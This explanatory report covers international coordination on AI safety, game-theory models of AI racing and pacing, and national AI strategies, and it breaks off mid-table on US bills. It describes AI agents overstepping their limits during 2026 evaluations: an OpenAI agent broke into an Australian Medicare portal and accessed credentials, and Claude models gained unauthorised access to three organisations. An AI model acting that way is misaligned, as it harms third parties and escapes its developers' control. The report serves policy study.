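# International coordination on AI safety and the pull of national competitiveness

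## What is international coordination on AI safety, and who takes part?

International coordination on AI safety is the work that governments, international organisations, companies and researchers from different countries do together to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It ranges from joint statements that require nothing of their signatories to treaties, which create legal duties. Governments began in earnest in 2023, when Britain held the first of a series of AI summits. They have a practical reason to cooperate, because AI in one country can cause harm in another. In June 2026, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while looking up health statistics.

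Most of these governments also want their own AI industries to win, which makes them less willing to coordinate. Everyone benefits when one country makes AI safer, but a country that slows down to do so bears the disadvantage alone, and a rival may overtake it. Employees of the leading AI companies described the same problem in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement they published in late July 2026 and more than 1,200 of them signed. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised the statement, every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own.

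### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts today may not count next year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the term more broadly to include leading models in specialised fields and the AI agents built on them, and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision.

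AI safety is the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The break-ins of 2026 fall somewhere between accident and loss of control, because nobody at the companies meant the agents to attack real targets.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One common kind is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discusses this kind of exercise. Developers often run such tests without the public version's safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do, which makes the tests themselves a source of risk.

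A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and regulating AI, usually with spending and targets. Safety is normally one aim among several. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Australia's government has courted investment from the big AI companies while setting up an AI Safety Institute to test models and an Office of AI to oversee national standards.

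A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law enforces, so breaking it does little harm beyond damaging the promiser's reputation. A binding agreement creates legal duties for those who join it, though many treaties have no court or inspector to enforce those duties.

### Who takes part

Governments can pass laws, prosecute, and keep a product off the market. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration cited national security to block OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, from launching their newest models, then relented after receiving safety assurances, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*. Few other governments can act so easily against frontier developers. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had no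 federal oversight of AI models. Australia does have computer-crime law, and Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued after the break-in that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones.

Governments mainly lack information, which the companies have. A developer controls the model, decides how to test it and keeps the logs. Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs to find its own incidents. OpenAI found the Australian one in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). No outsider could have done either review unaided. More generally, according to a World Internet Conference publication, outsiders can't easily tell from a company's statements alone whether it has fully put its safeguards in place.

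The Australian case shows how much governments can depend on what a company tells them. OpenAI's security team first told the affected agency by email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said in a fuller account, which Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) summarises, that the model had accessed credentials, among other things. The company's review had presumably found more by then, but an official who relied on the email would have started from the wrong facts.

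Academics and independent research groups have expertise and no product to sell or election to win. Their main weakness is that they usually get access only on the company's terms. After the July incidents, OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and Anthropic was negotiating a review by METR with access to all the transcripts. Experts without such an arrangement could only ask companies for information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case.

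Outsiders occasionally find evidence of possible AI misbehavior without needing anyone's permission. The research firm Transluce studied traffic captured by a Portuguese web archive and found 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, some of them crude and apparently failed hacking attempts. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but the firm would not confidently attribute these attempts to the company, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*. The evidence available to outsiders may not support a firmer conclusion.

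International organisations have no AI models of their own, and most cannot compel anyone to act. The main exception is the European Union, which can pass law for its member states. International organisations can bring rivals together and give them a common vocabulary. The United Nations Security Council heard from AI company leaders in September 2026, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, writes guidance that they can adopt at home.

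### Forms of coordination, from loosest to tightest

A political declaration is the easiest form of international coordination to get, and it states what its signatories want without obliging them to act. On 21 September 2026, during the annual gathering of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries signed a statement calling for global oversight of AI and guardrails on its development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway started the initiative.

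In a shared scientific assessment, experts from several countries try to agree on what the evidence shows. The World Internet Conference report is one example. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors came from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba and from British, French and Brazilian institutions. No government has to accept the findings, and the group excluded military AI.

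Joint testing requires more trust, because the tester sees information that a developer would rather keep private. It can involve two governments, or a government and a foreign company. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, has evaluated how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sustains long hacking operations, and OpenAI (2026) cited the findings when it disclosed its July incident. Such institutes also run tests with one another.

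Company commitments reach the people who actually build the models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the US government's official name for AI since an order of the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

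1. controls inside the company on what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord is also a promise by American companies to the American government, and it matters abroad only because people everywhere use or encounter the companies' models.

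Incident notification means one party telling another that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency was an example, though not a good one. Regular arrangements for notification are rare. The World Internet Conference group looked at public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It judged that more than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, but fewer than 30% had them for notifying each other of risks across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Because the group used only public information, it would have missed confidential channels.

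A common standard commits everyone to the same definitions, tests or forms. Without one, testers in two countries can use different benchmarks on the same model and reach different conclusions, and neither country knows how to interpret the other's result. In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists items of information that make reports compatible across countries, and each country can adapt them to its own rules.

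Treaties are the most binding form of coordination. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it take on legal duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used. The convention covers more than frontier AI, and it does not limit how capable a model may become.

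This ordering is rough. For example, an incident-reporting duty that a parliament has written into law binds a company more strongly than a technical standard nobody has adopted.

### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, much of the case for coordination was based on potential harms. The companies then began to disclose actual harms of a new kind, most of them small.

The first incident to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July its security staff detected and stopped an AI agent inside their systems, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models, which it had been testing internally, were responsible. The news prompted Anthropic to check its records, and on 30 July it reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had tried to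 notify all three on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. In early August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. By September Anthropic had added a fourth case, and Google made a similar disclosure that month.

The company did not report in either of the July posts that it had told a government. The victims were private organisations, so perhaps nobody thought it necessary. The Australian case was different because the victim was the government.

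On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later identified activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau as well. The Medicare portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, wrote that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

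The delay angered the Australian government at least as much as the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's timeline, which is based on documents a minister tabled in parliament in November. In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders to discuss working together. The email to Services Australia arrived on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

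Australia was responsible for some of the remaining delay. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. No government system had detected the intrusion in June. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as attributing its own month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

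Canada waited even longer to be told. The attempts to get into its national archive took place on 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce told the government about them in late September, roughly four months after the first. Canadian officials saw no sign that any had succeeded.

Politicians quickly took up the incidents, though these tended to strengthen existing plans. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare breach on 24 September and ordered an urgent review to consider new laws and a possible police referral. His government was already preparing legislation on AI standards. It had also joined the 22-country statement three days before the public learned of the breach, but the prime minister's office already knew by then, and The Straits Times reported that the government used the breach to bolster its case for joining. Canada had just closed a two-month consultation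 on AI transparency that covered agents and incidents, among other topics, officials told Global News (*Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say*).

O'Neill and Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that some US politicians called for federal guardrails within days of the July disclosures. The clearest sign of the disclosures' effect is in the White House Accord, in which companies committed to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Four of the signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had already disclosed incidents of this kind.

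The link to "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker. The Straits Times carried a report that the Hugging Face break-in triggered the statement, which came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. But the statement is about AI systems taking over AI research, a worry that predates the break-in, so the incident probably contributed to it without being the main cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman did not, although he said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt.

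## Why do countries and companies find it hard to slow down alone?

Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when the fear of being overtaken forces everyone to race. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might get ahead, and pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. The models reach quite different conclusions, mostly because researchers make different assumptions about how much the winner gains and how much everyone loses in a disaster.

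### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the basic argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

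Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random value between 0 and µ. When µ is high, the outcome depends mostly on capability, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. Each team keeps cutting until the gain and the loss balance, at s = µ/(e × n). If µ is at least e × n, no team cuts at all. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

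With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, both settle at s = 0.5, or half of full precautions. If one team alone returned to full precautions, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5%, and the less careful team would probably build the AI.

More rivals make this worse. A team that expects to win one time in five has less to lose from recklessness than a team that expects to win every other time. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, again with e = 1 and µ = 1:

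| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that making capabilities public raises the average risk. The leader then knows exactly how far ahead it is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. Leaders with a large lead take more care than they would without this information, but close races are common enough to outweigh that.

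Both patterns have exceptions. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 56% when two teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then likely to be a very capable team with little reason to take risks.

The result about information also assumes that the teams choose once and have no chance to react, so they can use knowledge of a rival's progress to compete but not to enforce an agreement. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, since the two are equally bad at e = 1. Later papers drop both assumptions, which weakens the case for racing.

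### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

The popular argument against slowing down alone is that a rival will build the technology if we don't, and that this would be worse. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the argument this way before disputing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust game, each side prefers to be careful if the other is too, and races only because it fears that the other will. A promise of restraint therefore achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma unless something changes the payoffs, but in a trust game it can be enough for each side to believe the other.

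Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the think tank RAND, derive both games from a single formula in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a smaller chance, x. If either or both accelerate, both countries lose c because of the added danger.

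Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration. With a low shared cost, c = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the country on the left:

| c = 1 | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Race** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Racing earns 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival and 5 instead of 3 against a racer, so both race and end up with 5. Now raise the shared cost to c = 3:

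| c = 3 | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country facing a careful rival now does better by being careful too. Its best choice switches at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, getting 3 rather than 1, so mutual racing remains stable even when both countries hate it.

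*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's security equals its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so slowing down for safety can only reduce a side's security. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. States that put survival first would then be in a trust game. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

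How close AGI seems also affects whether countries can hold back. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose between caution and racing in every round until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to race permanently if the other abandons caution. This threat can sustain mutual caution even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely in any given round and that mutual caution leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual racing. Under those conditions, a country that races first gains a one-round head start, which seldom decides the outcome, and its rival then races until AGI arrives. As AGI seems to get closer, the head start matters more and the threat deters less, so agreement becomes harder as it becomes more urgent.

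### When would a country choose to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before two self-interested states stopped developing superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. Four variables decide which is better for it:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
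- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be much larger.
- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can work. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances.

Different values of these variables produce four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
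| Preemption | Both race | Low cost of lost control |
| Trust | Both pause or both race; either is stable | Evenly matched states, medium cost |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Clear lead, medium cost |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | High cost |

For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues put the border between Preemption and Trust at C ≈ 1.6. A state would join a mutual pause only if it thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It would pause while its rival raced only if C were at least about 8.9. The gap between these thresholds is a fair measure of how much harder it is to slow down alone than together. With more uncertainty (σ = 0.2), the gap narrows as the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

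The incentives change when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 3. The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and has a lot to lose from a disaster. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If the states were evenly matched, the same C would produce a trust game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pressure on whoever is behind.

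All these thresholds depend on the assumption that a racing winner loses control 15% of the time. Roussel and colleagues defend the figure with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Those are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Lowering the risk to 5% would change the thresholds, and evenly matched states would race up to a C of about 2.9.

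Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control of AI as large, pointing to open letters, polls and new safety institutes. That is probably true, but a pause depends on how that harm compares with the prize for winning the race, and the prize may look bigger too. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two of the pause model's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, so they aren't neutral about the answer. But their formulas are public, so anyone can try other inputs.

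### Racing and pacing over time

Real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The danger depends on three things:

- The capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
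- The safety threshold is the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a racing firm.
- The disaster hazard is the rate at which a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good might strike. It is zero while the frontier stays at or below the threshold and positive above it, where it may grow with the distance.

A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because models already beyond the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

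A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level on the threshold move along it together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. If safety lags too far behind the frontier, waiting costs the leader too much, so it keeps racing.

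Fudenberg and Koh then compare the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous racing from the threshold is, with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

For example, suppose r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.4, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, so the effective hazard is also h. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace together, they run no risk and their profits grow at 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.3 − 0.08) = 1/0.22, or about 4.5 times their current rate of profit. If they race together, their profits grow at 0.2 but they face disaster at rate h, so racing is worth 1/(0.1 + h) times that rate. Racing is worth more than pacing at h = 0.05 (6.7 times) but less at h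 = 0.2 (3.3 times), and the two are equal at h = 0.12.

This compares the firms' payoffs when they act alike, which doesn't by itself settle whether one would race while the other paces. With a constant hazard, however, 0.12 is also the lower cutoff, since (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.12. This is because a firm racing alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced, and it earns at least as much. Whenever joint racing pays more than joint pacing, either firm can therefore get at least the joint racing payoff by defecting, and restraint won't last.

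The upper cutoff determines whether racing by both firms can also be an equilibrium, and it depends on α itself. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so at h = 0.2 the firms are in the middle region and face the trust game again. Both would rather have 4.5 than 3.3, but a firm that slows down against a rival that never will is safer only briefly and loses ground permanently. Racing by both stops being an equilibrium only when h is above 0.30, because the brief safety is then worth having even against such a rival.

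Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because racing gains a firm less when the safe speed is already high. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.08 and 0.20, so firms can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag before a rival can see a new capability. A firm can race in secret during that lag and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the example with h = 0.2, a firm that races in secret gets 3.9 if the lag is one unit of time and 4.8 if it is three, compared with 4.5 for continued pacing. Pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is under about 2.3 units. The length of the lag doesn't matter below the lower cutoff, where pacing always fails, or above the upper cutoff, where it always lasts.

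This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing about a rival's progress often raises the risk, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and the prospect of that response discourages both from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal work. For governments, the equivalent problem is verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its promise.

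Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, and say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The fit is uncertain. A government that counted the deaths and damage from a disaster as well as lost profits would find pacing easier to accept. If it instead cared mainly about its position relative to its rival, its β would be close to α. Under their formulas, the lower cutoff would then shrink towards zero while the upper one stayed the same, leaving a wide range in which the outcome depends on trust.

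*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines how much one developer could achieve alone. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three limit the share of computing power they spend on capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The White House Accord doesn't slow the labs in the model at all, because its audits leave each of them free to choose its speed.

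These figures come from a scenario, and Gan sets how strong the competition is so that the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. The exercise therefore can't show that real labs would race this hard. If they do, it gives a reason to expect that a common rule would achieve much more than one company setting a good example.

### Is racing rational?

The case for racing depends heavily on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let one country take control of the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that this would happen. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's systems, but not one whose systems are only slightly behind. A lead may also be hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centres behind it. AI that rapidly improved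 itself could open up a bigger gap, but the leader would then be more likely to lose control of its own systems and so lose its advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risks and racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a country still does just as well by racing when its rival holds back (3 either way) and better when its rival races (1 against 0).

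Their case therefore also needs to show that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Racing can persuade a rival that it has to race too, creating the contest the first country feared. This is plausible if the rival hasn't yet decided, but it does little to reassure a government that believes its rival has already chosen to race.

Supporters of racing also reply that a careful leader may be overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use some of it for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues accept that careless development is faster, so the least cautious developer may well win the race. But they question whether the United States would use its lead this way, and whether China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead. The leader would also have to know how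 big its lead was.

AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Other factors in the decision to race are even harder to measure. There is no agreed way to estimate the chance of losing control, the value of winning or the speed at which safety research advances. Modest changes in any of these can turn a situation in which two rivals must race into one in which they could stop.

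Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, but governments may disagree about them. If they do, one government that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race. For example, if one government believes the table with c = 1 and the other believes the table with c = 3, the first races whatever the other does. The second expects this and races too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1.

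## How do national AI strategies weigh growth against safety?

Whether a government races or holds back depends partly on what it wants from AI, which it usually sets out in a national AI strategy. Canada published what most people regard as the first in 2017, and by the end of 2025, 95 countries had one. A strategy normally combines goals, such as becoming a world leader in AI, with ways of reaching them, such as research grants or new laws. It also lists principles to respect, such as privacy. Few governments present growth and safety as rivals, but they choose between them later, when they set budgets and pass, weaken or delay laws.

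### What the strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, compared 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and kept only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country, excluding general digital strategies and plans for a single sector. They also left out documents they couldn't obtain or that weren't in English. They counted updated strategies separately from the originals, so some countries appear more than once.

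Faveri and Bhasin read each strategy to draw up a list of recurring themes. Then they read them all again and recorded whether each theme was present, copying out the passage that justified the decision. The number of national strategies with each theme is in brackets:

| Part of the strategy | Common themes | Less common themes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Building national capacity (61), becoming an AI leader (59) | Human rights (23), national security (15) |
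| Instruments | Supporting national research (71) | Public consultation, laws and regulation (under 30 each) |
| Principles | Ethical use of AI (68) | Human dignity, diversity and inclusion (under 35 each) |

Almost every government promises both research money and ethical AI, but most don't propose laws or consultations to support the ethical promise. Faveri and Bhasin warn that this can become ethics washing, in which a government adopts the language of ethics without the commitments. The low count for national security may be less significant, since many governments publish separate defence strategies.

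National AI strategies match their regional strategies to varying degrees. African countries follow the African Union's strategy closely, perhaps because many have little capacity to develop AI policy on their own. EU members share the European Commission's economic aims and its emphasis on regulation, but most give less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries agree with their regional strategy on broad ethical values, but much less on goals and instruments.

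These counts are good evidence of what governments felt they ought to mention, but weak evidence of how they would choose when growth and safety conflict. Fifty-one of the 74 strategies date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT had made frontier AI a political issue. "Ethical use" mostly means privacy, transparency and trust, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future researchers add AI safety frameworks to the list of themes. Their method also gives a passing mention the same score as a funded programme.

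The World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries comes closer to measuring what governments have built. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only seven had them for the indicator covering resources, willingness to govern and capacity to carry out the rules. About a fifth had them for controlling the deployment of risky systems.

Money is easier to find for growth. The main figures that governments and companies announced in 2025 mix public money, private plans and targets, so they show the scale of the ambition but don't allow a ranking:

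| | Main growth strategy | Money or computing power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) | Mostly private, including $500 billion that the Stargate venture planned to invest in data centres over four years |
| China | "AI Plus" plan (2025) | A state AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), besides local subsidies and company spending |
| European Union | *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) | A target of €200 billion in public and private investment, €20 billion of it for very large computing centres |
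| United Kingdom | *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) | A target of 20 times more public computing power by 2030 |

### The United States

The White House opened its Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan's more than 90 measures fall under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. On safety, the White House wanted research into how models work and how to control them, and tests by government experts of whether frontier models pose national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. But it also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, so that less would go to states with burdensome rules.

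The federal body responsible for the testing gets only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

No US federal law places general safety duties on frontier developers. Instead, the administration relies mainly on the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised to police themselves. On the day they signed it, President Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". The one-page text leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

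Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration was not leaving companies entirely alone, however, since it had already held back new models from OpenAI and Anthropic on national security grounds. The White House seems to prefer case-by-case decisions to standing rules. This lets it move quickly, but a developer has little way of knowing in advance what would get its model blocked.

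#### The fight over state laws

Several states have written their own rules. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Connecticut passed a broad AI law later that year.

The Trump administration and much of the industry want a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the dispute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national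 standard".

The White House has opposed Republican bills too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's opposition didn't hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%.

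*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December debate on the question between Fiefia and Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Schruers said companies need one consistent approach because conflicting definitions and duties are hardest on small businesses and might drive some services out of a state. He said preemption for its own sake wasn't the objective. Fiefia replied that the states had acted because Congress hadn't. He thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed freezing state laws for even three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

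#### The bills before Congress

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists dozens of proposals, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes another that senators were negotiating in September. These four would affect frontier developers most directly:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
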